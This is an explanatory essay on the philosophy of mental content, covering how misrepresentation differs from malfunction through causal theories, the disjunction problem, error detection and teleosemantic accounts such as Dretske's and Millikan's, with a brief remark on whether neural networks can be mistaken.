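# Error and malfunction in mental representation, and whether trained AI systems can be wrong in the same sense

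## What it is for a mental state to represent something, and to get it wrong

A mental representation is an internal state that stands for something and can do so correctly or incorrectly. Beliefs, memories and perceptions are the usual examples. A belief that spring is coming is about spring, and it is true or false depending on whether spring is coming. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality. A theory of mental content tries to explain what makes a state about one thing rather than another, or about nothing at all. This problem is often named after Franz Brentano (1838–1917), who held that nobody can desire chocolate unless chocolate is somehow present to the mind.

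The hard test for a theory of content is to explain how a mistake differs from a malfunction. Someone who takes a cow for a horse in the dark is mistaken, though her eyes and brain may be working normally, whereas a heart that stops pumping has failed without being mistaken about anything. The explanation also bears on the newer question of whether the internal states of a trained AI system can be wrong about the world, or whether the system can only fail to do what people want of it.

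### One mistake, taken apart

Suppose a woman walking past a field at night sees a cow by the fence and thinks a horse is there. Her brain produces the same pattern of neural firing that horses trigger by day. We can call this pattern her "horse" state.

The firing is the *vehicle*, the physical state that does the representing. Its *content* is what it represents as being the case, here that the thing by the fence is a horse. The *target*, a term from the philosopher Robert Cummins, is whatever she is using the state to represent on this occasion, here the animal by the fence, which is a cow. The content fixes a *correctness condition*, the way things must be for the state to be correct. In this case the target must be a horse. It is a cow, so the state is a misrepresentation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the same analysis of a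 case in which someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat.

The error is a mismatch between content and target, so inspecting the neurons alone would not reveal it. The same firing would have been correct if a horse had been by the fence. It would also have been correct with the cow still there if the state's content had been "large farm animal". Whether the woman is mistaken therefore depends on what her state means, and a theory that assigns it the wrong content will also get this wrong.

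A full theory would explain why the firing represents anything, why the animal by the fence is its target, and why its content is "horse". The theories below mostly address the last of these.

### Why error matters to representation

Smoke in a forest means fire in the sense that philosophers, following Paul Grice, call natural meaning, which leaves no room for falsehood. If the grey cloud over the trees turns out to be dust, it did not mean fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts Colleen's spots, which mean that she has measles only if she does, with the sentence "Colleen currently has measles", which means that she has measles whether she does or not. Beliefs are like the sentence in that they can mean that something is so even when it isn't.

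Many philosophers go further and treat the capacity for error as essential to representation. The "horse" state can be about horses alone only if applying it to a cow counts as an error. If no application counted as wrong, the state's content would exclude nothing. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, quotes Fred Dretske, one of the founders of the causal approach, as saying that a system's power to get things right amounts to anything close to meaning only if the system can also get things wrong. Adams and Maher open an essay on the philosopher John Haugeland with a passage that distinguishes recognising a thing, which a person can get wrong, from merely responding to it, which can be neither right nor wrong.

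Thoughts about things that do not exist raise a related difficulty. Someone can hope to meet a unicorn even though there are none. Roderick Chisholm argued from such cases that aboutness cannot be a physical relation, because a physical relation can hold only between things that exist. The sun cannot shine on a garden, for example, unless there is a sun and a garden. A common reply is that the thought of a unicorn is built from representations of things that do exist, such as horses and horns. This reply is harder to apply to a supposed individual such as the planet Vulcan, and philosophers still dispute which cases it covers.

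Some things seem capable of error only because people treat them that way. Feser (2010) recounts Dretske's example of a faulty doorbell. When it rings and nobody has pressed the button, we may well call the ring false, because a doorbell's purpose is to tell us that someone is pressing the button. But people gave it that purpose, and nothing in the wiring makes the ring false. Not every representation can depend on people in this way. Papineau points out in *Teleosemantics* that if mental states got their truth conditions from being interpreted, and interpreting them took further mental states, those states would need interpreting in turn, without end. Some states must therefore have content of their own, and so a capacity for error of their own.

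### The simplest proposal

Most work on the problem since the late 1970s has been naturalistic, meaning that it tries to explain content in the terms of the natural sciences. According to Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984), such a theory has to complete the sentence "R represents S if and only if C" without using words such as "means", "refers" or "believes" in the condition C, because meaning, reference and belief are what the theory is supposed to explain.

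Resemblance is an old but poor candidate for C. If a portrait resembles its sitter, the sitter also resembles the portrait, but the sitter does not represent the portrait. Resemblance also cannot distinguish between identical twins. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her twin Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was the one in front of the camera. This suggests causation as another candidate, which has a direction, holds between particular things and is as natural a relation as any.

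The simplest proposal, which Fodor later called the crude causal theory, is that a state represents whatever causes it. A cow caused the "horse" state of the woman at the fence, so the theory implies that cows are among the things the state represents and that her state is correct. The same reasoning applies to anything else that might cause the state, so the theory leaves no room for error. Fodor argued more generally that a cause has to be actual to cause anything, so if a state's cause is also its truth condition, the state can have a truth condition only when that condition holds.

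A more careful version defines what a state represents by its overall pattern of activation, rather than by what triggers it on a single occasion. On this view, the "horse" state represents horses because it generally correlates with horses, and an occasional activation caused by something else is an error. The view is intuitive, but it faces what Fodor named the disjunction problem.

### The disjunction problem

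To see how it arises, suppose that the woman's "horse" state has fired 100 times, with 95 firings caused by horses and 5 by cows at night. The table compares four contents that one might assign to the state.

| Candidate content | Firings that it fits | Firings left over as errors |
|---|---|---|
| cow at night | 5 of 100 | 95 |
| horse | 95 of 100 | 5 |
| horse or cow at night | 100 of 100 | 0 |
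| animal | 100 of 100 | 0 |

On the theory under test, a state's content is whatever the state correlates with best. "Horse" fits 95% of the firings, but "horse or cow at night" fits all of them, so the theory implies that the state means this disjunction (an "or" statement). The five firings at cows would then be correct, and the record would contain no errors. Any other cause can be added to the disjunction in the same way, including a stuffed horse or a blow to the head that sets the state off tomorrow.

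Even if 95% of a mental state's occurrences coincide with horses, a correlational theory cannot explain why the other 5% are errors. Correlations are strong or weak, and as Fodor observed, there is no such thing as a miscorrelation. To call those cases errors, one must already have decided that the state is about horses.

Under Dretske's own definition, from his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a state R indicates a condition C only if the probability of C given R is 1, against a fixed background. In the count, the probability of a horse given a firing is 0.95, so the firing does not indicate a horse at all. It does indicate a horse or a cow at night. It also indicates an animal, but Dretske counts only the most specific information a state carries as its content. "Horse or cow at night" is more specific than "animal", so the content is again the disjunction.

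One could also measure the correlation in the other direction, by how often a kind of thing sets off the state when the woman meets one. Suppose she has met 100 horses and 20 cows at night, and 95 of the horses and 5 of the cows set off the state. "Horse" then scores 95%, higher than "horse or cow at night", which scores about 83% (100 out of 120). Robert Rupert built a theory on roughly this measure in 1999, restricted to natural kinds such as animal species. Without that restriction, the result would depend on what she happened to meet. If she had met only five cows at night and mistaken all five for horses, "cow at night" would score 100%. Even with the restriction, the theory must rule out the horse-shaped pattern on the retina as what the state represents. Whenever a horse sets off the state by sight, that pattern does so too, and it can never be a less reliable trigger than the horse.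 Rupert's best reply is probably that retinal patterns are not a natural kind.

The retinal pattern belongs to a second difficulty, the distality problem, which is to explain why the state represents the animal in the field and not a nearer link in the causal chain. Roche and Sober argue in *Disjunction and Distality* that a theory built only from causes and probabilities has to solve the disjunction and distality problems at once, and they call this the hard problem for such theories. The disjunction problem is somewhat wider than the problem of error. Suppose the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" makes a listener think of dogs. The listener has made no mistake, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* remark, but a causal theory must still explain why "dog" does not mean "dog or question about Fido".

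### Two attempts to save the correlation

Dretske's first answer was that what sets off a state during learning fixes its content. While the woman was learning what horses are, a teacher made sure that only horses set off the state, so anything else that sets it off later causes an error. Fodor objected that learning has no clear end and that innate states have no learning period at all. His main objection was that a cow at night, which sets off the state now, would presumably have set it off during the lessons too. The lessons therefore tied the state to "horse or cow at night", even though no cow happened to appear. Dretske could answer that the teacher would have corrected the woman, but then the content depends on what the teacher intended to teach. An intention is itself a mental state with content, and the theory was supposed to explain how mental states get their content.

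The other attempt counts only correlations in normal circumstances, such as good light, a clear view and a sober observer. In daylight only horses set off the state, so it means "horse". Even if this is right about daytime, the state might mean "horse" in good light and "horse or cow" in bad light. The daytime correlation doesn't determine what the state means at night, so something else must explain why it would still mean "horse" then.

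Another problem is deciding which circumstances are normal. We know this for a thermometer, where the column of mercury stands for the air temperature and a vacuum in the tube is one of the conditions for a good reading. Fodor compared this with a coin in his pocket, whose diameter changes very slightly with the temperature of both his body and the air. We could say that the coin registers air temperature, with a steady body temperature as the normal condition, or the reverse. Neither description is better, because the coin is not for measuring anything. Fodor concluded in 1984 that the distinction between normal and abnormal circumstances is secure only for things that have a purpose. Instruments get their purpose from their makers, so a naturalistic theory would need purposes that do not come from anyone.

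### Fodor's own remedy

In 1987 Fodor tried a way of doing without purposes, and he refined it in his 1990 book *A Theory of Content*. The idea, asymmetric dependence, is that the cow's power to set off the "horse" state depends on the horse's power to do so, and not the reverse. Cows at night set it off only because they look like horses. Break the link between horses and the state, and the link with cows goes too. Break the link with cows, say by giving the woman a torch, and horses still set off the state. A state then means "horse" if three things hold:

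1. It is a law that horses cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes it does so only because horses do, while horses would cause it regardless.
3. The dependence holds at one and the same time, and is not a matter of which link came first.

The third clause deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs, in which a bell comes to cause salivation only because food already did, yet no one would say that salivation means food.

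The theory gives the right result for the cow at night without counting how often the state fires. The main objection is that it presupposes meaning. The "horse" state is a neurochemical event, and many things, such as a well-placed electrode, should be able to cause it whether or not horses can. Why, then, should a cow be able to cause it only because horses can? The natural answer is that the state means "horse" and the woman takes the cow for one. But this answer uses the state's meaning to explain the dependence, which was itself supposed to explain the meaning. Several critics raised this objection in the 1990s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal theories reports no agreed way to distinguish the causes that fix content from the rest without presupposing meaning.

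### What a solution has to supply

All these proposals lack a standard that the "horse" state can fail to meet. The standard has to apply to the five firings caused by cows just as it applies to the 95 caused by horses, so it cannot come from whatever caused a particular firing. It also has to be definite enough to exclude cows. And if the theory is to be naturalistic, the standard cannot depend on what a teacher, a maker or an onlooker has in mind.

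It can't be a matter of what usually happens, either. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, asks us to take seriously the possibility that nothing is coloured. Our experiences of colour would then all be wrong in the same regular way. Whether or not we believe this, a theory of content should not rule it out in advance. If the made-up count were reversed, so that cows caused 95 of the firings and horses 5, and the state meant "horse", the woman would have been wrong 95 times. A theory of content has to be able to make sense of that.

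Teleosemantic theories base the standard on biological function, while rival normative theories base it on the norms of reasoning. Either way, the standard must allow that a person can fail to meet it even when nothing in them is broken, as may well be true of the woman at the fence.

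## Seeming right, reasonable error, culpable error and malfunction

*Subjective satisfaction* occurs when a system's own check registers success, whether or not the world is as represented. For example, suppose someone mistakes saccharin for sugar and stirs some into her coffee. The coffee will taste sweet, because saccharin binds to the same receptors on the tongue as sugar, and she will feel sure that she was right. But there is no sugar in the cup, and her body gets no energy from the saccharin.

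The woman at the fence was in the same position, since nothing in her experience indicated that the animal she took for a horse was a cow. Her mistake was probably reasonable. Other mistakes are culpable, because the person had enough reason to avoid them, and others result from a malfunction. A theory of error has to distinguish all of these.

### When the check passes

A belief can seem right without being right, and the reverse. Chewing the leaves of the plant *Gymnema sylvestre* blocks the sweet receptors for a while, and real sugar then has almost no taste, so the true belief "there is sugar in this" can seem wrong. For someone who hasn't chewed the leaves, swapping the sugar in a cup for saccharin leaves the sip tasting just as sweet, but the same belief changes from true to false.

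In §258 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary of a private sensation by writing "S" on every day that it occurs. Only the diarist's own impression settles whether today's sensation is the one he originally named. Whatever seems right to him will then be right, and Wittgenstein remarks that this only means that we cannot talk about "right" here. Philosophers disagree about what the passage shows about sensations, but the remark applies to any theory of content. If a sweet taste were enough to make the belief that something is sugar true, someone who tasted saccharin and believed it was sugar would be right.

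The drinker is mistaken, but whether the tongue is too depends on what its signal means, as with the "horse" state. The tongue is mistaken if the signal means "sugar" but not if it means "something sweet".

### Failing without being faulty

If the taste for sweetness has the function of steering people towards energy, it fails to perform that function when they drink saccharin, even though nothing is wrong with their tongues. Similarly, a healthy heart in a body that has lost its blood may contract normally but have nothing to pump, so it fails to perform its function without being defective.

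A *failure of function* occurs whenever a part doesn't do what it is for, whatever the cause. It is a *malfunction* only if the cause is a fault in the part itself. We can test for a malfunction by changing the part's surroundings while leaving the part as it is. For example, a sound heart that can't pump because the body has lost too much blood will pump again if someone restores the blood in time, but a heart with a torn valve will leak in any body.

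The test depends on which conditions we count as fair. We do not call a heart faulty because it cannot pump frozen blood, but we would call it faulty if it could pump enough blood only while its owner lay still. A theory that relies on functions therefore has to explain what determines the proper conditions as well as what determines the function.

### Toribio's three kinds of wrongness

Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, divides the ways of going wrong into malfunction, "mindless misrepresentation" and "cognitive error". She is replying partly to Haugeland, who held that we cannot distinguish a mistake from a malfunction in biological terms. In her first case, she falls on the steps outside her house because an optical illusion makes her see ten steps instead of twelve. Her eyes and brain may be working properly, yet she has misrepresented the number of steps. If arthritis had caused the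 fall, there would have been a malfunction but no misrepresentation, because she would have seen the steps correctly. A sudden neural accident that gave her double vision could have produced both malfunction and misrepresentation.

The illusion is a case of mindless misrepresentation, in which a system gets the world wrong and nobody can hold it responsible. Her example of cognitive error is Joe, a trained logician who knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learnt from a reliable source that Paris is larger than St. Louis. He then asserts that St. Louis is larger than London, although what he knows implies the opposite. If asked for his reasons, he will be able to see for himself where they go wrong. We can say that Joe should have done better, which we would not say of someone fooled by an illusion.

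Toribio sees another difference between the cases. On her analysis, seeing ten steps was wrong in that it made her fail at the task of getting safely to the street, whereas Joe's assertion would be false even if he never had anything to do with any of the three cities. She supports the contrast with an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor. Saying "I'm sorry" after a quarrel may reconcile two people, and it does so because of what the words mean. A loud explosion nearby might also reconcile them by frightening them into forgetting the quarrel, but the explosion means nothing. So what the words mean cannot consist in their power to reconcile people. She concludes that theories based on biological function, which define right and wrong by success in some task, can account for mindless misrepresentation but not for cognitive error. Explaining cognitive error in the terms of natural science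 is what she calls the hard problem of normativity.

She also compares her three classes with distinctions in Anglo-American criminal law, which normally convicts people only if they committed a criminal act with a guilty mind. Mrs Griffiths, who was 85 and had senile dementia, suffocated her sleeping granddaughter, whom she took for a wild animal. A court does not hold such a person responsible, because her mind was not working properly, just as we would not blame a faulty gas heater for giving off carbon monoxide. Ngok Keir, in Sudan, heard noises outside his house and threw his fish spear at what he believed to be a marauding monkey. He killed a woman who was harvesting sorghum. Nothing was wrong with his mind, but the court acquitted him after evidence showed that monkeys often came into the crops there and that spearing them was legal.

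Mrs Griffiths illustrates malfunction, and Keir corresponds to mindless misrepresentation. A sane offender with no excuse corresponds to Joe. Toribio grants that this comparison may seem stretched, since a criminal need not be mistaken about anything, but she argues that both Joe and the criminal have broken a commitment and that others can hold them to account for breaking it.

### The careful reasoner who is wrong

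Keir's error does not fit the "mindless" category very well. Seeing ten steps involved no reasoning, whereas Keir inferred from the noise that a monkey was nearby, an inference Toribio describes as appropriate. Like Joe, he could have given good reasons for his belief. If "mindless" means "without reasoning", his error was not mindless. If it means "not culpable", which is roughly how Toribio ends up defining it, then every justified false belief is a mindless misrepresentation, even that of a scientist who follows the best evidence of her day to a false conclusion.

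A *reasonable error* is a misrepresentation produced by a properly working mechanism that uses its evidence as it should. The term covers both the illusion on the steps and Keir's belief about the monkey, without implying that Keir failed to think. Bielecka and Miłkowski (2024), in *Representationalism and rationality*, describe another clear case. Alice is waiting at a bus stop with no timetable. She remembers that the bus usually comes at 9:05, but the company cancelled the service the day before. A rational agent who represents her situation well enough will choose means that are likely to work. Alice has chosen means that cannot work, so she is either irrational or misrepresents her situation. She has done nothing irrational, so she misrepresents it.

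Alice's case also raises a difficulty for Toribio's larger conclusion. Her belief that the bus is coming would be false even if she had nowhere to go, just as Joe's claim about St. Louis would be. So if the hard problem is to explain a kind of falsehood that isn't a failure at a task, blameless false beliefs raise that problem as much as culpable ones do. Culpability raises the separate question of what a reasoner should have done with her evidence.

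An error is reasonable, not culpable, if a more careful reasoner with the same evidence might also have made it. Anyone with Alice's memories might have waited for the bus, but no careful logician would have drawn Joe's conclusion. The evidence should include whatever the person could easily have checked. If the woman at the fence had a torch in her pocket and was about to lead the animal home as her own horse, her mistake might well be culpable. Care cannot prevent every error. In the chapter *More about Error*, for example, Cummins calls errors "forced" when they occur because the system of representation cannot express the truth.

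A culpable error differs from a malfunction in that the reasoner already has the ability to correct it. Joe will probably withdraw his claim once someone asks him to go through the steps. If a brain injury made another man reverse every such comparison, however often he went over it, we would send him to a neurologist and would not blame him. Many cases between these two are unclear, and the law does not leave them to doctors alone. Under the M'Naghten Rules, which English judges drew up in the nineteenth century, whether a defendant is ill is a medical fact, but the court decides whether the illness excuses her.

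### Sound and faulty, correct and incorrect

A mechanism can be sound or faulty whether its representation is correct or incorrect, so four combinations are possible. The table extends Toribio's steps to give a case of each.

| | Representation correct | Representation incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Mechanism sound** | In good light, she sees twelve steps, and there are twelve. | An optical illusion makes her see ten steps where there are twelve. |
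| **Mechanism faulty** | Brain damage makes every staircase look as if it had ten steps, and she comes to one that has ten. | A neural accident gives her double vision, and she sees more than twelve steps. |

The woman with brain damage is right by luck. She walks down the ten steps safely and has no reason to suspect a problem, so someone would have to test her on other staircases to find the fault. Her case and the illusion, in which a sound mechanism gives a wrong answer, show that we cannot tell whether a mechanism is sound just from whether its answer is correct.

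The case of double vision is more controversial. Bielecka and Miłkowski compare misrepresentation to a valid argument with a false premise, in which the reasoning is in order but the conditions for a true conclusion do not hold. They would not attribute an action's failure to misrepresentation if physical damage, such as a brain lesion, caused the failure. This seems too strict, because Mrs Griffiths's illness caused a false representation of what lay in the cot, and she acted on it. Toribio accepts in a footnote that malfunction can produce mindless misrepresentation, with Mrs Griffiths as the example, so Toribio's classes overlap.

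Joe belongs in the same cell as the illusion because the table leaves out culpability. It also leaves out subjective satisfaction, so the person on the stairs may feel equally sure of her count in all four cases.

### Must a system be able to detect its errors?

Anyone reading the table knows how many steps there are, but the person on the stairs may not. In *Interaction and Representation*, Bickhard holds that representation requires a system to be able to detect for itself when its representations are wrong, a condition he calls system detectable error. An error that only an outsider could recognise does not meet this condition.

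His main argument is that a state can be correct for a system only if it can also be incorrect for that system, so the system must have some way to register the difference. If only an observer could ever tell that the state was false, it would be true or false for the observer, and the system would have no representation of its own.

Bickhard uses the argument against theories that say a frog's internal state represents flies because of the evolutionary history of such states. On these theories, the frog is in error when a pebble sets off the state. But the frog knows nothing of its evolutionary history, so it cannot compare that history with what is happening now. Bickhard objects to Fodor's asymmetric dependence for the same reason, since no animal can examine which of its causal links depend on which. He also gives a counterexample, in which a transmitter molecule docks on a receptor in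 a cell's surface and sets off activity inside the cell. A poison that mimics the transmitter can set off the same activity, but only because the transmitter can. The dependence runs in one direction, as Fodor's theory requires, yet the cell does not seem to have mistaken the poison for anything.

Another argument, made by Bickhard (2009) in *The interactivist model*, is that a system unable to detect its errors could neither learn nor use them to guide its behaviour. An animal cannot correct a mistake if it cannot register that something went wrong. Bickhard allows that detection may be fallible and occasional.

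An old sceptical argument holds that we cannot detect errors in our own representations, because checking them against the world would require stepping outside ourselves to compare the two. Bickhard avoids this comparison by looking at actions and their expected results. A frog that sees a fly can flick its tongue and eat, and something in the frog indicates that doing so will lead to a certain internal state. If the frog flicks its tongue and does not enter that state, its surroundings were not as the action required, and the failure can affect what it does next. The explanation is not circular, because the frog can reach or miss the internal state without representing it.

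Saccharin shows a limitation of this approach. The system checks only whether the expected internal state came about, and saccharin produces the expected taste. If the drinker expected only that taste, her expectation was true, and on Bickhard's account she made no error. If she also expected the energy that sugar provides, saccharin would fail that check. But the system could still be wrong only about things it can check.

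In *What does it mean to represent?*, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) simulated a small neural circuit in which a "salt" unit becomes active at the sight of something white. If the substance then doesn't taste salty, an error unit fires and inhibits the "salt" unit. Other error units respond when something unexpected is present. An ordinary feed-forward network, in which signals pass only from input to output, has no such error units. Suppose a network of this kind, sorting faces by age, classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as "old". Following Bickhard, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya hold that it has made no mistake "from its own perspective", because it has correctly indicated the presence of wrinkles. Someone who thinks the network's state meant "old" could answer that the network was wrong and had no way to find out.

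### Checking representations against each other

A system that cannot compare its representations with the world directly may still compare them with one another. Bielecka and Miłkowski based an account of error detection on such coherence checks in their 2020 chapter, *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms*. Their later paper explains the idea with the Watt governor, a spinning device that regulates the speed of a steam engine. The governor responds to changes in the engine's speed, but it cannot allow for the possibility that it is measuring the speed wrongly. A more advanced controller could compare two or more independent speed indicators to track their accuracy. Bielecka and Miłkowski consider a breakdown in the governor to be only a failure of function. They say that the mechanisms inside a person can misrepresent only if they respond to the accuracy of their own representations.

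This need not involve awareness. Bielecka and Miłkowski cite experiments in which people learned to hold back a response to masked signals that they did not consciously notice. They infer that the brain was correcting misrepresentations that the people did not know about.

In *What is Misrepresentation?*, Bielecka (2025) holds that the most important requirement on a theory of representation is the ability to determine that a representation is incorrect, and in what way. Her own theory meets this requirement with coherence checks.

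Representations can agree and all be false. A few remarks after the one about the diary, Wittgenstein mentions someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that the news is true. Two speed indicators driven by the same slipping belt can also agree while both are wrong, so it matters that the indicators are independent. Even when they are, a disagreement shows only that at least one of them is wrong.

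A more serious worry is that pursuing coherence may itself cause errors, as when people adjust a belief to fit something they have already done. *Koherencja drogowskazem prawdy?* (2020), a commentary on the Polish version of Bielecka's book, considers models of perception, motor control, episodic memory and cognitive dissonance in which maximising coherence appears to systematically produce misrepresentations. It concludes that these counterexamples are only apparent and that coherence can still be the basis of what it calls epistemic hygiene.

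### Errors that nobody detects

*Error detection is not necessary for representation*, a paper in *Mind & Language*, rejects the detection condition as unmotivated and too strong. Its counterexamples come from visual illusions. Some explanations of illusions attribute false representations to the visual system, but a theory that requires error detection does not count these as representations.

A stick half under water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. She can discover the error by running a hand along the stick, but her visual system will keep producing the same result. Defenders of the condition could reply that the whole person, rather than the visual system alone, has to detect the error. But then the same visual state might be a misrepresentation in someone who could touch the stick and no representation at all in a creature that could only look.

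It seems better to treat an error and its detection as different facts. Before 9:05, Alice had no sign that anything was wrong, but her belief about the bus was already false. If a friend had driven past at nine and offered her a lift, she might never have found out, but the belief would still have been false. Bickhard can accept this, because he requires only that she could have detected the error. But the error must exist before she can detect it, so something other than detection must make it an error. His argument from learning shows only that a creature that learns from its mistakes must be able to register them. It leaves open whether a creature that never learns can make mistakes.

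On a more modest view, the ability to detect errors is evidence about content. Bielecka and Miłkowski find this view in a passage where Fodor compares himself and Macbeth with a frog. The mere appearance of a dagger sometimes startles Macbeth, but he and Fodor can both recover from their mistakes, whereas a frog cannot tell flies from pellets. Bielecka and Miłkowski endorse this evidential claim as well as their stronger one, and it is much easier to defend. If an animal spat out a pellet and then ignored pellets, we would have some reason to think that its state had been about food. A frog that snaps at pellets all its life gives us no such evidence. It may be wrong about food every time, or right every time about something small, dark and moving, so we need some other way to establish what its state represents.

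## How teleosemantics derives a standard of correctness from function

Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which the content of a representation depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* traces the programme to mid-1980s works by the philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau. Functions are appealing because a part can fail to perform its function, and because in nature nobody has to assign one. If an internal state had the function of matching some condition in the world, it would have a standard it could fail to meet.

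The usual test case is a healthy frog that snaps at a dark pellet. Teleosemanticists mostly agree that functions determine the content of the state that causes the snap, but they disagree about whether the frog has made a mistake.

### Functions that go unperformed

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. Teleosemanticists usually explain this difference by history. Hearts that pumped blood helped past animals survive and reproduce, which is partly why animals have hearts today. The noise always accompanied the pumping but did nothing to help. A part's *selected-effect function*, also called its etiological function, is the effect that explains, through past selection, why the part exists or persists.

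In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that Z is the function of X if and only if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this seems to leave no room for malfunction, since a stopped heart doesn't pump and so pumping would not count as its function. The definition also counts some effects as functions when they aren't. If a man grips a live electric pole and the current prevents him from letting go, his grip persists because it lets current through him, but that is not the grip's function.

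Later definitions therefore require that the effect was selected for, but not that the part still produces it. On Karen Neander's 1991 definition, the function of a part is whatever such parts did that increased the fitness of the organism's ancestors and so led natural selection to favour the genes responsible. A damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because earlier pineal glands did so and their owners benefited. Something can even have a function that it almost never performs. Papineau notes that sperm are for fertilising eggs, although nearly all of them die without doing so.

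The best-known alternative is Cummins's systemic account, on which a part's function is its contribution to some activity of the larger system. Critics object that this does not explain malfunction, since a heart that has stopped contributes nothing to circulation. Some defenders reply that a part malfunctions when it behaves in a statistically unusual way. This would not help much with error, even if it is right about hearts, because a state that means "horse" could be wrong about most of the animals that trigger it.

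The selection need not be ancient, or even genetic. Some versions count only recent selection, because penguins' flippers no longer have the function of flight, although their ancestors' forelimbs did. Many theorists also count learning, in which rewards preserve some responses and not others. But these functions always depend on history, so Swampman, an imaginary chance duplicate of a man, would have no such functions. *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics* (Rama, 2024) examines whether such theories mistakenly use evolutionary history to explain what is happening in an organism now.

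### From function to correctness

Suppose a mechanism in the frog's brain has the function of producing a state R when condition C holds. C is then the correctness condition of R, so R is incorrect if it occurs without C. The frog's history determines what the mechanism is for, so nobody has to decide what counts as correct. The standard is also purely descriptive, because calling R incorrect compares it with what such states did for the frog's ancestors and does not imply that the frog ought to have done anything else.

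Correlation alone would not provide a standard of correctness. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares a person with normal vision to someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. At first the wearer reaches left for things on the right, and it is natural to say that the visual system has misrepresented where those things are. The wearer's visual states carry just as much information about those locations as the other person's, but they fail to guide the hand to the correct place, and guiding it there is plausibly part of their function.

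Since a heart has a function but represents nothing, a theory must also explain which functions are representational, as well as which condition is C. (Whether it can then keep error apart from malfunction is a further question.)

C is hard to identify, as the case of the frog shows. Frogs snap at anything that is small enough, dark and moving. In a pond, most such things are edible insects, but a frog will also snap at a dark pellet flicked past it. Let R be the state of the frog's visual system that triggers the snap. The table lists three candidate contents for R and what each implies about four things that might trigger R.

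| If R means... | Fly | Edible beetle | Dark pellet | Experimenter's hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "there is a fly" | correct | error | error | error |
| "there is frog food" | correct | correct | error | error |
| "there is something small, dark and moving" | correct | correct | correct | error |

Each content fits the frog's evolutionary history. Its ancestors got food by snapping at small, dark, moving things, many of which were flies.

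### Dretske: indicators recruited by learning

Dretske proposed in 1986 that a state R represents a condition C if R has the function of indicating C. Indication in his strict sense requires a perfect correlation, so nothing can indicate what is not the case. But a state can have the function of indicating C and fail to perform it.

Dretske looked for "nature's way of making a mistake" in ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull the bacteria towards magnetic north, which in their habitat also leads them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria will follow it up into water that kills them. This looks like misrepresentation if the function of the magnets is to indicate where there is little oxygen. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have indicated it correctly.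 Dretske saw no way to choose between these two functions, because the magnets indicate where there is little oxygen by indicating the direction of the field.

His answer was to turn to learning. In his 1988 account, a state R comes to represent C in two steps:

1. R indicates C while an animal is learning.
2. Because R indicates C, learning recruits R as a cause of some movement, which gives R the function of indicating C.

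Suppose a bird learns to peck when R occurs. Today's occurrence of R is the *triggering cause* of today's peck. The *structuring cause* is the fact that R indicated C and pecking at those times brought a reward, which explains why R came to control pecking. The content of R therefore helps to explain the bird's behaviour.

Learning was also meant to solve the distality problem. An animal that can always learn new ways of detecting food has no fixed list of nearer signs that its state might represent. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so every animal's list is complete by then.

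*A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner, 2022) argues that the account cannot give a state definite content and also allow for a realistic amount of error. If indicating requires a perfect correlation, R represents whatever it correlated with perfectly during learning, and errors can occur only later, in a different environment. But real animals make mistakes throughout training. If a weaker correlation is enough, the bird can make mistakes while it learns, but R will have correlated to some degree with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks. Each of these also correlated to some degree with the reward, so learning does not single out one of them as what R represents.

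The frog's snapping seems to be largely innate, and in 1988 Dretske reserved the kind of content that explains behaviour for states that learning has shaped. We could say that evolution, rather than learning, recruited R, but then the problem of the bacteria returns, because R indicates food only by indicating something small, dark and moving. If the frog's ancestors ever snapped at a floating seed, R never strictly indicated food at all. That would favour "something small, dark and moving" as R's content, and the frog would be right about the pellet.

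### Millikan: what the consumer needs

Millikan set out her account in a 1984 book and a 1989 paper, "Biosemantics". She starts from how a representation is used, and on her view every representation passes from a *producer* to a *consumer*. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers dive for cover. The producer and consumers in this case are different animals, but they can also be parts of one animal. In the frog, the visual system produces R, and the mechanisms that aim and flick the tongue consume it.

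According to the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R represents C on Millikan's theory if three conditions hold:

1. A producer makes R for a consumer, and selection or learning has adapted the two to work together.
2. R belongs to a set of states that correspond to conditions in the world by a systematic rule, which pairs R with C.
3. This correspondence is a Normal condition for the consumer to perform its function.

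*Normal conditions*, with a capital N, are the circumstances that help explain how a part performed its function when it was selected. They need not be common. For example, an egg within reach is a Normal condition for a sperm, though very few sperm ever meet one.

The waggle dance of honey bees shows why Millikan requires a systematic rule. The direction and length of the dancer's run vary with the direction and distance of nectar, and other bees fly accordingly. Bees still respond to dances because of past occasions when the nectar was where the dance indicated under this rule. A dance that points to an empty field is therefore false, even if the bees happen to find flowers on the way.

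The function of the frog's prey-catching mechanism is to feed the frog. When it did so in the past, there was food where the frog snapped. Food other than flies would also have fed the frog, but a small, dark, moving seed would not. So R means "there is frog food", and a frog that snaps at a pellet is in error even though nothing in the frog is broken. R only had to coincide with food often enough for such mechanisms to persist.

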